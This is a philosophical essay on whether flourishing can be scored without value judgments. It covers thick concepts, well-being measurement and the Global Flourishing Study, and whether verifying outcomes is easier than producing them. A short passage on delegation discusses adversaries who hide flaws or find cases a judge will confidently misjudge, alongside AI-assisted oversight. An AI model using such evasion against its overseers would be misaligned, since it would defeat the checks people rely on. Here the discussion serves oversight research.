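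Suppose, as a new case, that a hospital replaces its anaesthetic with a slightly safer drug. Patients feel the whole operation and scream, but the drug permanently erases their memory of it and they wake up cheerful. This resembles the naval surgery because the pain is part of a treatment that helps the patient. It also resembles torture because the staff could have prevented the pain. Classifying the case requires deciding whether pain matters when nobody remembers it, and how much extra risk would be worth taking to avoid it. Someone who understands what is bad about cruelty can at least start on these questions, whereas an outsider with a list of past cases has no reason to give one resemblance more weight than the other. But competent speakers would probably disagree about this hospital too, even though understanding the point of the concept would help them see which questions to argue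 about.

### Separable parts

Some philosophers take the disentangling argument to show that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept cannot be separated. Roberts argues that it works only against someone who accepts both separability, the claim that the parts can be separated, and descriptive equivalence, the claim that the descriptive part alone covers exactly the same things as the whole concept.

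An example from Simon Blackburn, which Roberts discusses, shows how separability can be true without descriptive equivalence. Imagine people who say "fat" with a sneer. The description and the sneer are separate, since everyone knows what "fat" means without the sneer. But these people might not use their sneering word for the tenor Luciano Pavarotti, who was fat, because they admired him too much. An outsider who applied the word to every fat person would therefore make mistakes.

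We can write this in terms of sets. Let D be the things that fit the description, and E the things that deserve the evaluation because they fit it. The thick concept covers only the things that are in both:

C = D ∩ E

C is the same set as D only if everything that fits the description also deserves the evaluation. Hare was committed to this, because he held that anyone who calls something good for having certain features must call everything else with those features good. Blackburn's sneerers show that someone can reject that commitment and still separate the description from the evaluation.

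Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, leave the descriptive part of the concept incomplete. On their analysis, a distribution is just if it is good and has certain properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of "just" doesn't specify these properties. An outsider can learn that the word applies only to distributions, but not whether a just distribution gives equal shares or shares according to need. To find that out, she has to know which properties make a distribution good, or at least which ones the insiders think do.

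Their analysis of "courageous" contains a second evaluation. Roughly, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh that harm. Whether a climber who risks her life for a record is courageous or foolhardy depends on how much the record is worth, so nobody can identify even the candidates for courage without ranking goods. A similar analysis of "cruel" might say that a cruel act is bad because it makes someone suffer for the sake of goods too small to justify the suffering. This handles the cases of the cat, the surgeon and the guard. In the hospital case, the verdict depends on how the extra safety compares with suffering that nobody remembers.

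Elstein and Hurka have a good answer to the view that thick concepts have no parts. Their answer is less useful to a designer who wants a descriptive rule, because "good" still appears in the analysis. An evaluator built on it would need a second evaluator to rank the goods. For flourishing, nearly all of the judgment would depend on this second evaluator, because the descriptive part of the concept includes little more than the fact that the subject's life can go well or badly.

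### Learning from finitely many cases

People learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to unfamiliar acts with a fair amount of agreement. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that a concept learned this way must have a pattern to learn. If cruel acts had nothing in common descriptively, the examples would give a learner no basis for classifying the next act, and agreement between people who had learned from different examples would be a coincidence. The paper argues against particularism, which rejects the generalist view that moral judgment depends on a suitable supply of principles. In one cautious version of particularism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

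They support their view with an example in which descriptive facts change a moral verdict. Someone learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life and judges it right, then learns that many more people died as a result and judges it wrong again. Kirchin's chocolate example has the same structure, but he uses it to suggest that no list of descriptive facts will ever be complete. The promise example seems to follow a rule, roughly that a life matters more than a promise and many lives matter more than one. A rule for the chocolate example is harder to state. Neither example shows whether some rule covers every case.

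A defender of shapelessness can reply that learners do pick up a pattern, but an evaluative one. Once they see what makes the examples cruel, they look for the same thing in other acts. Roberts describes this as a real resemblance that isn't descriptive. This explains why people agree, but not how a learner gets from what she sees and hears to a verdict. Her brain is finite, so it presumably reaches verdicts by some regular process, which creates a pattern in what she calls cruel. The shortest description of that pattern might be a description of her brain. Such a description wouldn't help Hare's anthropologist, who has to find the pattern by looking at the acts. It might be enough for an evaluator, which has to return the right scores but not explain them. However, the pattern is in the learner's verdicts, which could be wrong.

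Philosophers sometimes propose a descriptive pattern directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers kind acts such as clearing a neighbour's snow, adopting a stray cat and standing up to a bully. It suggests that all these acts benefit others by treating them as ends in themselves, and that we can understand benefit as an increase in happiness. But "treating them as ends" sounds moral, and equating benefit with happiness takes a side on the question about the city whose residents live to 95, comfortable and alone. Someone who already knows what is good for people could use this pattern, but an evaluator of flourishing can't assume that knowledge.

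Even if nobody ever finds a descriptive pattern, values might not be the reason. Pekka Väyrynen compares thick words such as "cruel" with "pain". Perhaps the pains of all sentient animals have nothing in common except that they are pains, so nobody could group them without using that word or one like it. This wouldn't make "pain" an evaluative word. Similarly, there might be no other words for the group that "cruel" picks out.

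The evidence for shapelessness is suggestive at best. Roberts notes that McDowell doesn't claim to prove it, and adds that nobody has a conclusive argument for the opposite view either. Kirchin denies that philosophers can establish shapelessness by reflection, and he also rejects the weaker claim that investigating how people use words will confirm it. He expects that no investigation will settle the matter, and concludes only that we are justified in supposing that evaluative concepts could be shapeless.

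### Whether "cruel" means that something is bad

Väyrynen doubts that evaluation is part of what a thick word means, which the arguments so far mostly assume. He thinks that people who call an act cruel take it for granted that such acts tend to be bad, but that what they say can be true even if that assumption is false. He relies on the way people use words whose values they reject. Someone who sees nothing admirable in sexual restraint won't want to say that Isolde is chaste or that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. If the praise were part of what the sentence claims, denying the sentence would normally remove it. People can also say, apparently without contradiction, that Isolde is chaste whether or not that is a good thing.

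However, some evidence suggests that badness is part of the meaning of "cruel", since this would easily explain why "That was cruel, and not bad in any way for it" sounds like a contradiction. A word might also carry two evaluations, one in its meaning and one in the background, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Both sides claim only to give the best explanation of how people talk, and neither explanation is clearly better.

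If Väyrynen is right, an evaluator could classify an act as cruel without condemning it. But the evaluator might still have to rank goods, because Väyrynen's view concerns the overall verdict, and he allows that a thick word's meaning can contain a narrower evaluation, such as the reference to greater goods in "courageous". His view is less convincing for flourishing. It is fairly easy to imagine someone saying that Isolde is chaste and that chastity does her no good, but much harder to imagine them saying that she is flourishing and that her life is going well in no respect, because "flourishing" means little more than that a life is going well.

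### What the objection needs

Philosophers often conflate three claims when they deny that anyone can describe a thick concept in neutral terms. The first is that the concept has no short descriptive definition. The second, called shapelessness, is that the things it covers share no descriptive pattern at all. The third is that nobody can track those things without the evaluative outlook that goes with the concept. Positions in the debate differ on these claims.

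| Position | Is there a short descriptive definition? | Is there a descriptive pattern? | Could an outsider track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Possible, though English may lack the word | Yes | Yes |
| Elstein and Hurka | No, only a partial description | Their analysis allows one | In principle, though it is very unlikely |
| McDowell | No | Probably not | No |

Without a short definition, a scoring rule that uses only descriptive concepts has to be long. The orthogonality thesis allows long scoring rules, so the lack of a short definition does not support the objection to the agent built from parts.

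Shapelessness seems to be a more serious problem for the construction, but it doesn't refute it by itself. By supervenience, outcomes with the same complete description must get the same score, so there is some function from descriptions to scores even if the outcomes that score highly have nothing else in common. Shapelessness would make that function very hard to supply, because nobody could write it as a descriptive rule, and descriptive similarities to past cases would not reliably show how to score new ones. But this doesn't establish what an evaluator would need instead, so the objection must also claim that only a mind with the relevant values could supply the scores.

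The objection therefore needs a strong form of the claim about tracking. It is not enough that a human anthropologist would probably fail, because the evaluator might be able to compare many more cases than she could. The claim rests on an intuition about what she could do, and that intuition is weakest for observers very unlike her. She could also predict what the insiders would call lewd, much as Barnett's language model predicts what people would call good. "What these people would call lewd" describes their behaviour, and if they apply their own word correctly, it covers the same acts as "lewd" does.

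Philosophers usually exclude this sort of description because it relies on the insiders' mastery of "lewd", and they want a description that people can understand without the concept. That makes sense in a debate about meaning, but an evaluator can still use the description. Its weakness, as with any predicted verdict, is that the insiders may be wrong. They may call the dance lewd because they dislike foreigners, when by their own standards it isn't. To correct them, the anthropologist would need to understand what they object to in lewdness, and according to the disentangling argument she needed that understanding from the start.

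Even then, Williams asks her only to grasp the community's outlook in imagination, not to adopt it. If that is enough, an evaluator might be able to apply a standard it doesn't hold. The objection would then need a separate argument that such a grasp is unstable or that it involves caring about the standard.

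## What measuring flourishing leaves to judgment

Social scientists already score flourishing, whether or not anyone can describe it in neutral terms. They ask people about their lives, turn the answers into numbers and average them. An evaluator could do the same arithmetic on the predictor's forecasts of how the people in each outcome would answer. The arithmetic requires no value judgments, but researchers also have to make less neutral decisions about what to ask, how to combine the answers and how to tell whether the result is any good.

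### Three constructs

Psychologists call what a measure is supposed to capture a "construct". In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), Alexandrova distinguishes three constructs that psychologists use for well-being.

| Construct | What it takes well-being to be | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of feelings | More pleasant emotion than unpleasant | People report their feelings, often several times a day |
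| Life satisfaction | A person's own judgment of how life is going overall | Survey questions about life as a whole |
| Good functioning, or flourishing | Strengths such as competence, close relationships, achievement and a sense of meaning | Survey questions about each strength |

Each construct misses some people who are doing well. Researchers who ask about life satisfaction will miss someone who is doing well but complains about everything. Those who add up feelings will miss a tortured artist whose life is going well, even if she sincerely endorses it. In the earlier example of the city, the residents who live to 95 with entertainment made to suit them would probably score best on feelings, while those with demanding work that they chose might score better on functioning. The choice of construct therefore largely determines which plan is chosen.

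The choice can also affect policy. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that high incomes improved people's evaluations of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later studies have disputed the finding about emotional well-being. Still, a government that relied on the original paper would have had to choose between life evaluation and emotional well-being before it could say whether economic growth was making people better off.

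The psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues hoped to avoid imposing a view of the good life by letting people judge their lives by their own standards. Prinzing, in *Positive psychology is value-laden*, argues that this doesn't work. Diener's measure combines satisfaction with feelings, so it counts pleasant feelings as good even for a workaholic who would give up any amount of pleasure for a promotion. A researcher could drop the feelings and ask people only how well their lives are going by their own standards. But people who think that only pleasant experience matters would have to answer by remembering how they had felt. Memory gives most weight to intense moments and to how things ended, so after many good years and one bad month, such a person may report that her life is going badly, which is a mistake by her own standard. People also complete these questionnaires in seconds, and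 a little reflection can change their views about what makes a life good. The principle that people should judge their own lives is also a value, though a popular one in liberal democracies.

### From questions to a score

In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) reported the first results of a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries (counting Hong Kong as one), weighted to represent each country's adults. They define flourishing, roughly, as the degree to which every aspect of a person's life is good, including the community and surroundings. As in Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "just", the definition contains the word "good", so it doesn't by itself tell an evaluator what to count. The researchers decided what to count by choosing twelve questions.

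| Domain | What respondents rated from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Happiness | How satisfied they are with life; how happy they usually feel |
| Health | Their physical health; their mental health |
| Meaning | Whether what they do is worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can always give up some happiness now for more later |
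| Relationships | Whether they are content with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would want |
| Finances | How often they worry about monthly expenses; how often they worry about safety, food or housing |

Several of these questions require respondents to make the judgment themselves. The study doesn't specify what promoting good involves, so a scrupulous person who notices her failures may score lower on character than a complacent one. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that people may misreport their own lives and that the answers mostly concern subjective aspects of flourishing.

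The overall score is the plain average of the twelve answers. Weighting them equally is a choice, since it implies that one point less worry about the rent makes up for one point less sense of purpose. It also makes the score depend on how many questions each domain has. Two more questions about health would have raised health's share of the score from 2/12 (about 17%) to 4/14 (about 29%).

Researchers must also choose whether to count money. According to *Flourishing at the end of life*, VanderWeele treats the other five domains as ends and financial stability as a means of sustaining them. In the global study, he and his colleagues take no position on this and report averages both with and without the financial questions. Including those questions reverses the order of some countries.

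| Country | Average without finances | Average with finances |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7.63 | 7.02 |
| Sweden | 7.04 | 7.10 |

These figures imply that Brazilians averaged about 4.0 on the two financial questions and Swedes about 7.4. Brazil scores well above Sweden if financial security is only a means to flourishing, but slightly below if it is part of flourishing. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating such averages as rankings, because people in different countries may interpret the questions and the scale differently. But even if everyone interpreted them the same way, someone would still have to decide whether to include the financial questions.

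One of the study's main findings is that average flourishing across the 22 countries was flat at about 7.0 between the ages of 18 and 49, then rose to 7.36 among people aged 80 or over. Earlier research, mostly on life satisfaction, had found a U-shape, with the young and the old doing better than the middle-aged. VanderWeele and colleagues think that young people are probably doing worse than they used to, but need more waves of data to tell whether today's young adults will catch up as they age. The pattern differs between countries, and in Poland and Tanzania flourishing mostly declined with age. It also differs between questions, as meaning and purpose rose with age while people's ratings of their physical health fell. An index that gave more weight to physical health would therefore show a smaller rise, and one that counted only physical health would show a decline.

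Researchers then have to validate the measure. A standard statistic, Cronbach's alpha, shows how closely people's answers to the different questions go together, up to a maximum of 1. In this study it ranged from 0.77 in Kenya to 0.96 in Hong Kong. This suggests that the questions have something in common, but not that it is flourishing. Researchers can also compare one measure with another. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (2026) compares a question about satisfaction with one in which people place their lives on a ladder between the worst and best possible. The stronger correlation is a reason to prefer the satisfaction question only if the flourishing measure is the better guide to how well people are living.

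Some findings are evidence about the measure as well as about the world. People who reported abuse in childhood scored lower on the overall index as adults, but they were more likely to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers. An index made up only of those activities would therefore suggest that abused children grow up to flourish more. Most people would reject that index rather than conclude that abuse is good for children, and they would be relying on a judgment about flourishing that didn't come from the index. Prinzing accordingly wants researchers to validate measures both with the usual statistics and by showing that the measures capture something that matters on a plausible theory of well-being.

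### A critique of the Harvard programme

The global study uses an index associated with Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. An anthropologist at the University of Connecticut published a broad critique of research on flourishing, including the programme's work. *A Critical Look at Flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2023) summarises the programme's response. VanderWeele accepts that researchers have relied too much on numbers and should ask more ordinary people what flourishing looks and feels like. He also agrees that researchers know too little about how ideas of flourishing vary between cultures, and have neglected injustice and inequalities of power. Scholars from several continents commented on the global study's questions, but he says Western perspectives still shaped them. Balance and harmony, for instance, perhaps get more attention in the East.

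However, VanderWeele resists proposals to leave out character. Critics worry that including it is paternalistic and encourages blaming victims for their misfortunes, and that ideas of good character vary between cultures. He replies that people across cultures value courage, justice and wisdom, and that very few would say they wanted to be cowardly, foolish and unjust.

This agreement may be superficial. Two people can agree that they don't want to be cowardly, because "cowardly" is a term of criticism, but disagree about whether refusing to fight in a war is cowardly. VanderWeele acknowledges that people understand these virtues differently, and an evaluator would have to score the disputed cases. *Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan* (2026), a review of theories and evidence, found that leading theories of flourishing share an emphasis on positive emotion, meaningful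 engagement and good relationships, but differ on virtue, physical health and moral functioning. The Harvard index counts both character and physical health, so anyone who uses it takes a side in that dispute.

### Mixed claims

Suppose a researcher reports that long commutes lower well-being. She can test whether people with long commutes have lower scores, but someone first had to judge what well-being is. Alexandrova calls this a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable rests on a value judgment. Values may also affect what the researcher chooses to study, how she treats volunteers, and how much evidence she requires before announcing a result, but these influences don't put a value judgment into the meaning of the result, as the definition of well-being does.

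In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between judging that something meets a standard, which he called characterising, and judging that the standard is good, which he called appraising. A physiologist who counts an animal's red blood cells can establish that it is anaemic without judging that anaemia is bad. Similarly, the researcher can turn her result into a conditional claim: "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower well-being." Anyone can assert this without believing that well-being is life satisfaction.

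If this works, an evaluator only has to characterise outcomes by checking them against a standard that other people have appraised. It would not need to share their opinion of that standard.

Alexandrova objects that the conditional only moves the value judgment, because someone still has to decide which definition follows the "if". Researchers could use the community's own definition, but communities disagree among themselves. They could test every definition, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. They could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but Alexandrova thinks it comes up too often for that. Economists who define well-being as getting what one prefers have to decide which preferences are "clean" enough to count, and researchers who study children have to decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also thinks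 that leaving the choice to others ignores what scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) defends the conditional version. Researchers could adopt the majority's definition, or report how many people accept each one. They might also choose a definition for the ordinary scientific reason that nobody had tested it yet. Philosophers or voters choosing a standard properly would consult scientists with relevant knowledge, so the knowledge about orphans could still be used.

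In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, Holroyd combines the two positions. He thinks that scientists should use conditional claims because these make the results harder to misapply, but that the choice of which conditional to test still reflects values. This seems right, because Peters shows that a conditional claim can be true whatever anyone values, and Alexandrova shows that someone's values usually influence which ones scientists test.

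The compromise works better for scientists than for an agent. A scientist can publish a conditional claim, such as "if flourishing is life satisfaction, plan A is better", without deciding whether flourishing is life satisfaction, but an agent choosing between plans for a city can't act on that claim unless someone has decided to use life satisfaction as the standard.

Holroyd also discusses a possible regress: a sociologist who asks whether religious people have more friends has to define "friend", and the definition may contain other words that require judgment. He replies that removing value judgments where possible is still worthwhile, just as laws against theft are worthwhile even though they don't prevent every burglary. Scientists can stop to discuss the judgments that remain, but nobody can do this for each forecast when an evaluator scores millions of them. Its designers would have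 to make those judgments in advance or leave them to the evaluator.

### Public procedures

Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims and make them objective in a different sense, by exposing the values in them to public scrutiny. She worries that scientists may impose a view of well-being on people who have good reason to reject it, or may fail to notice that they have a view at all. She recalls a Treasury economist telling a civil servant in London that cost-benefit analysis is simply what "evaluation" means.

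Alexandrova's three rules are that researchers should state the value judgments behind their measures, check whether their results hold on competing views of well-being, and consult the people concerned if the results don't hold. Her main example is a public consultation by the UK's Office for National Statistics between 2010 and 2012, which asked whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of well-being. The office ended up including as many items as it practically could, from happiness and life satisfaction to life expectancy and educational achievement. Alexandrova would go further and bring together scholars of well-being, the scientists doing the measuring, policymakers and a representative sample of those affected to deliberate about the options. She admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

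Peters thinks that conditional claims already deal with both dangers, because researchers who make them state their definition openly without recommending it. This is persuasive for published research, but less so once a government or a machine acts on the results, because people then have to live with the chosen definition even if nobody claimed it was the best one. Besser, in a review of Alexandrova's book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, worries instead that Alexandrova may be too quick to let politics settle questions that philosophers have left open. A fair procedure gives people a reason to accept a standard, but the verdict they reach could still be wrong.

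### Two societies

Two imaginary societies, scored from 0 to 10 on each of the three constructs, can illustrate what a standard leaves open.

| Society | Feelings | Life satisfaction | Functioning | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.33 | 5.8 |

With equal weights, Y does better. If feelings get a weight of 0.6 and the other two constructs get 0.2 each, X does better. Let *a* be the weight on feelings and *c* the weight on functioning. Life satisfaction makes no difference here because both societies score 6, so the gap between their totals is

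X − Y = 3*a* − 4*c*

X ranks above Y whenever *a* is more than four-thirds of *c*. More accurate data on how people in X and Y feel and function would not show what the ratio of the weights should be.

In Nagel's terms, anyone who has the weights can characterise X and Y by doing the sums, but choosing the weights requires appraisal. Sometimes the choice doesn't affect the ranking. If society Z scored 4, 5 and 3, it would do worse than X on every construct and therefore under any set of weights. Alexandrova's second rule is to look for results like this, on which the competing views agree. Comparing X with Y doesn't give such a result, because their ranking depends on the weights.

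Researchers could ask participants to supply the weights. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026) report in *Cohort update* that the Global Flourishing Study has begun asking participants how much they value the various domains. The answers should be informative, although many people had dropped out by then. The study retained 62% of its participants for its second annual survey, but only about a third of those in Brazil.

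Even complete answers might not produce a single score. Suppose that people in X care most about feelings and would choose weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while people in Y care most about functioning and would choose 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each society then scores higher by its own weights, with X ahead by 6.8 to 5.8 on X's weights and Y ahead by 7.0 to 5.2 on Y's. An evaluator that had to choose between the societies would need a rule for combining the two sets of weights.

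### Fixing the standard in advance

If designers fix the constructs, questions and weights before looking at any outcomes, people who disagree about politics can still compute the same score from the same answers, and nobody can adjust the weights to make a favourite plan win. Critics can also see which choices to challenge. Prinzing notes that psychiatrists once listed homosexuality as a disorder, and blames the mistake on value judgments that nobody had seriously questioned.

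A fixed standard also helps the defender of the agent built from parts. The evaluator is now a list of questions and a rule for averaging the answers. It has no stake in the result, and a designer could replace it by changing the weights. The people who designed the standard exercised rich judgment, but this is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't require the agent's makers to be free of values.

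The drawback is that the evaluator now scores people's answers, which may not track their flourishing. In the global study, people rate whether they are content with their relationships and whether those relationships are as satisfying as they would want. In the city described earlier, where people spend most of their days alone, residents who no longer want company could truthfully answer 10 to both questions. If they were also cheerful, healthy and free of money worries, their city could easily outscore one full of people who do demanding work and often fail at it.

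Contentment may be a reasonable proxy for good relationships among the people in the survey, most of whom presumably still want friends. It could fail in a city where people have stopped wanting friends, and a search through many plans may well find such a city. The designers could add a question about how much time people spend with friends. But to see that they needed it, they would have to judge that the city's score was too high, and they couldn't get that judgment from the standard they had fixed.

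## Whether judging an outcome is easier than producing it

People can notice that a city's score is too high without being able to plan a city, and can tell that a meal has gone wrong without knowing how to cook it. A defender of the agent built from parts can therefore reply that an evaluator needs some judgment, but far less than the agent it serves does. If so, the construction doesn't assume the intelligence it was supposed to explain.

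Leike (2023) argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is generally easier than generation. For example, spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and people can choose a smartphone they could never build. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as encrypting a message, which is much easier than breaking the encryption.

Judging takes less work than producing in both the sport and shopping examples, but only the shopper relies on values. The rules of a sport define winning, so a spectator can read the result off the scoreboard. No such rules settle how much battery life the shopper should give up for a better camera. How much computation judging takes is therefore a separate question from whether it needs information about what people care about. The first question bears mainly on the claim that an evaluator must be an agent that does its own search,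 and the second on the claim that it must have values.

### Checking a solution and finding one

Computer scientists have a precise version of the principle for some problems. In a sudoku puzzle, the solver fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Checking a completed grid means inspecting 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes, which takes a few minutes. If the puzzle starts with 50 empty cells, there are 9⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) ways to fill them. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but finding the solution still takes much longer than checking it.

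The class of problems called NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90. The certificate is 89, which a computer can check with one division, 8,633 ÷ 89 = 97. If the number has hundreds of digits, a computer can still do the division in a moment, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factor.

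The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it.

A sudoku checker can be simple because the rules of the puzzle contain the whole standard for a correct solution. The theory of NP is about how much work it takes to apply a standard that someone has already written down. If the whole standard for human flourishing were written down too, the defender's reply would succeed completely, because a short checking routine with no desires and hardly any knowledge could direct a far more powerful search.

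### Programs that halt

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people generalize too broadly from NP. Computer scientists define NP as a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so checking is unsurprisingly the easier task there. As an example outside NP, he gives the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. This is trivial, but no program can correctly decide in every case whether another program halts.

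For the proof, suppose that a program H could always determine whether a program halts. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "loops forever". H's output is wrong in both cases, so no such H can exist.

Several readers objected that the comparison is uneven, because the producer has to write only one program while the judge has to handle every program. It is easy to see that a program without loops or recursive calls will halt. One reader suggested semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes, as a better example. Picking two 300-digit primes and multiplying them is easy, but someone who sees only the product would probably have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime.

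How hard it is to judge an object also depends on what the producer supplies with it. In the semiprime example, if the producer hands over the two primes, the judge only has to multiply them and test that each is prime, which computers can do quickly. Another reader criticised the halting example for this reason, since the judge can ask a producer who claims that a program halts for a proof, and can reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

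A related comment defends the original principle for any fixed yes-or-no question. Suppose an algorithm A finds a proof in some proof system, S₁, whenever one exists. We can then define a second system, S₂, in which every proof is a blank page and checking it means running A. Checking a proof in S₂ is exactly as hard as finding one in S₁, so there is always some proof system in which checking is no harder than generating a proof in S₁. This is correct, but it assumes that S₁ already specifies what counts as a proof, and nobody has supplied such a system for the question "is this city flourishing?"

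### Delegation, adversaries and hidden flaws

In the longest exchange under the post, which was about delegating work, one commenter thought that people believe the principle because of everyday experience, not the complexity class NP. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. The commenter compared the halting problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. A customer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one.

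An evaluator could do the same by giving a low score to any outcome it can't judge with confidence. This would do little harm if the goal were paperclips, because there are plenty of clear cases to choose from. It would be a bigger problem if the goal were flourishing, because it would favour leaving the city as it is, as a rule against side effects would.

A defender of the halting example replied that sending back borderline cases doesn't help against an adversary, who looks for cases the judge will confidently get wrong. The defender added that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if they faced a death sentence for missing one. The first commenter answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching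 problems.

They also disagreed about security holes in software. A defender has to examine the whole program to find a flaw that an attacker may have hidden in one place. But the first commenter pointed out that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has identified it. Leike relies on the same observation. A person who can't find the bugs in a large program could ask a second AI system to point out suspicious lines and check only those. He acknowledges that it may be hard to know when to trust the second system.

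Another participant objected that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Someone also argued that a lack of known counterexamples means little, because a flaw that is hard to confirm would also be hard to recognise as a counterexample. The first commenter suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, especially in software, where attacking a program can prove that it has a security hole. This commenter looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

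This seems like good evidence about software, but scoring a city is different. A city could look excellent in every respect except for a secret prison in one basement. The evaluator or an assistant would have to search the forecast to find the prison, and search all of it to be confident that no such place exists. This supports the idea that judging can require something like agency, though a designer could assign the searching to a separate part that has no stake in the result.

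The other difference is that a successful attack proves that software has a security hole, whereas some disputes about flaws in a city have no comparable proof. If a critic points out that most residents spend their days alone, the evaluator can quickly confirm this from the forecast, but confirming it won't resolve disagreement about whether it counts against the city.

### Choosing a refrigerator

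Someone planning a wedding might want to know how many ways there are to seat 100 guests so that no two enemies sit together. The answer could take longer to compute than anyone will ever have, but the instructions are simple: try every seating plan and count the ones that work. By contrast, a shopper who wants to know which of forty refrigerators is best by her own long-term values can't write instructions for finding out, even ones that would take too long to follow.

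If she had a formula that quickly scored each refrigerator, she could score all forty and pick the highest. Choosing is hard for her because she has no formula for the score, so a faster computer wouldn't help her as it would the wedding planner.

This example depends on having only forty options. A city plan that involves 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so a search couldn't score them all even if each took a microsecond. Problems in NP often have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Even with a good way to score flourishing, finding a high-scoring plan would therefore still be hard, and searching would not produce the scoring method.

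A predictor could forecast how satisfied the shopper would be with each refrigerator after ten years. But someone would still have to decide whether to use that forecast as the score, as with the forecast verdicts on the city.

The table gives an example of each combination of computation and values.

| | Needs little information about values | Needs much information about values |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging takes little computation** | Is this completed sudoku correct? | Was it cruel to laugh at his singing? |
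| **Judging takes much computation** | Is this 600-digit number a semiprime? | Does this 5,000-page tax code treat people fairly? |

A friend who was in the room can probably answer the question about the singing in a second. She knows how long he practised, what he fears and how people in their circle tease one another, and she spent years learning what hurts people. So although she judges quickly, an evaluator that could replace her would be hard to build. The semiprime is the reverse case, because its standard fits in one sentence but may be impractical to apply.

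The tax code is difficult in both ways. An evaluator must first work out what the code does to millions of households, which takes a lot of computation but no value judgment. It must then decide whether a rule that helps families with children is unfair to people without them. More computation would help much more with the first task than with the second. In the agent built from parts, the predictor does most of the first task, so the evaluator mainly does the second.

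### Wei's five conditions

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei listed conditions under which tasks are easy to verify, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His five conditions are:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
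2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

The second and third conditions concern computation. The first requires a standard that people accept, and the fourth requires a check that matches it. For a goal such as flourishing, both depend on values. The average score in the Global Flourishing Study easily meets the conditions about speed, scale and ranking, since a computer could calculate it for a million forecast cities. It doesn't clearly meet the first and fourth, because people dispute what it should include and how to validate it.

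Wei also describes tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims are far harder to check than to make, such as the claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli, because it would take years to find out the diet's effects. A perfect predictor would remove that delay, but someone would still have to decide whether a longer life is worth duller meals.

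He adds that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a difficult mathematics exam in seconds, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check code without reading it. But someone first has to solve the exam questions to make the key. For flourishing, the equivalent of an answer key is a standard fixed in advance, such as a survey index.

### How well language models judge proofs

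Researchers have tested whether language models are better at judging answers than at producing them. In most of these experiments, an answer key or a group of experts supplies the standard. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how much skill judging takes, but they provide little evidence about where a standard for flourishing could come from.

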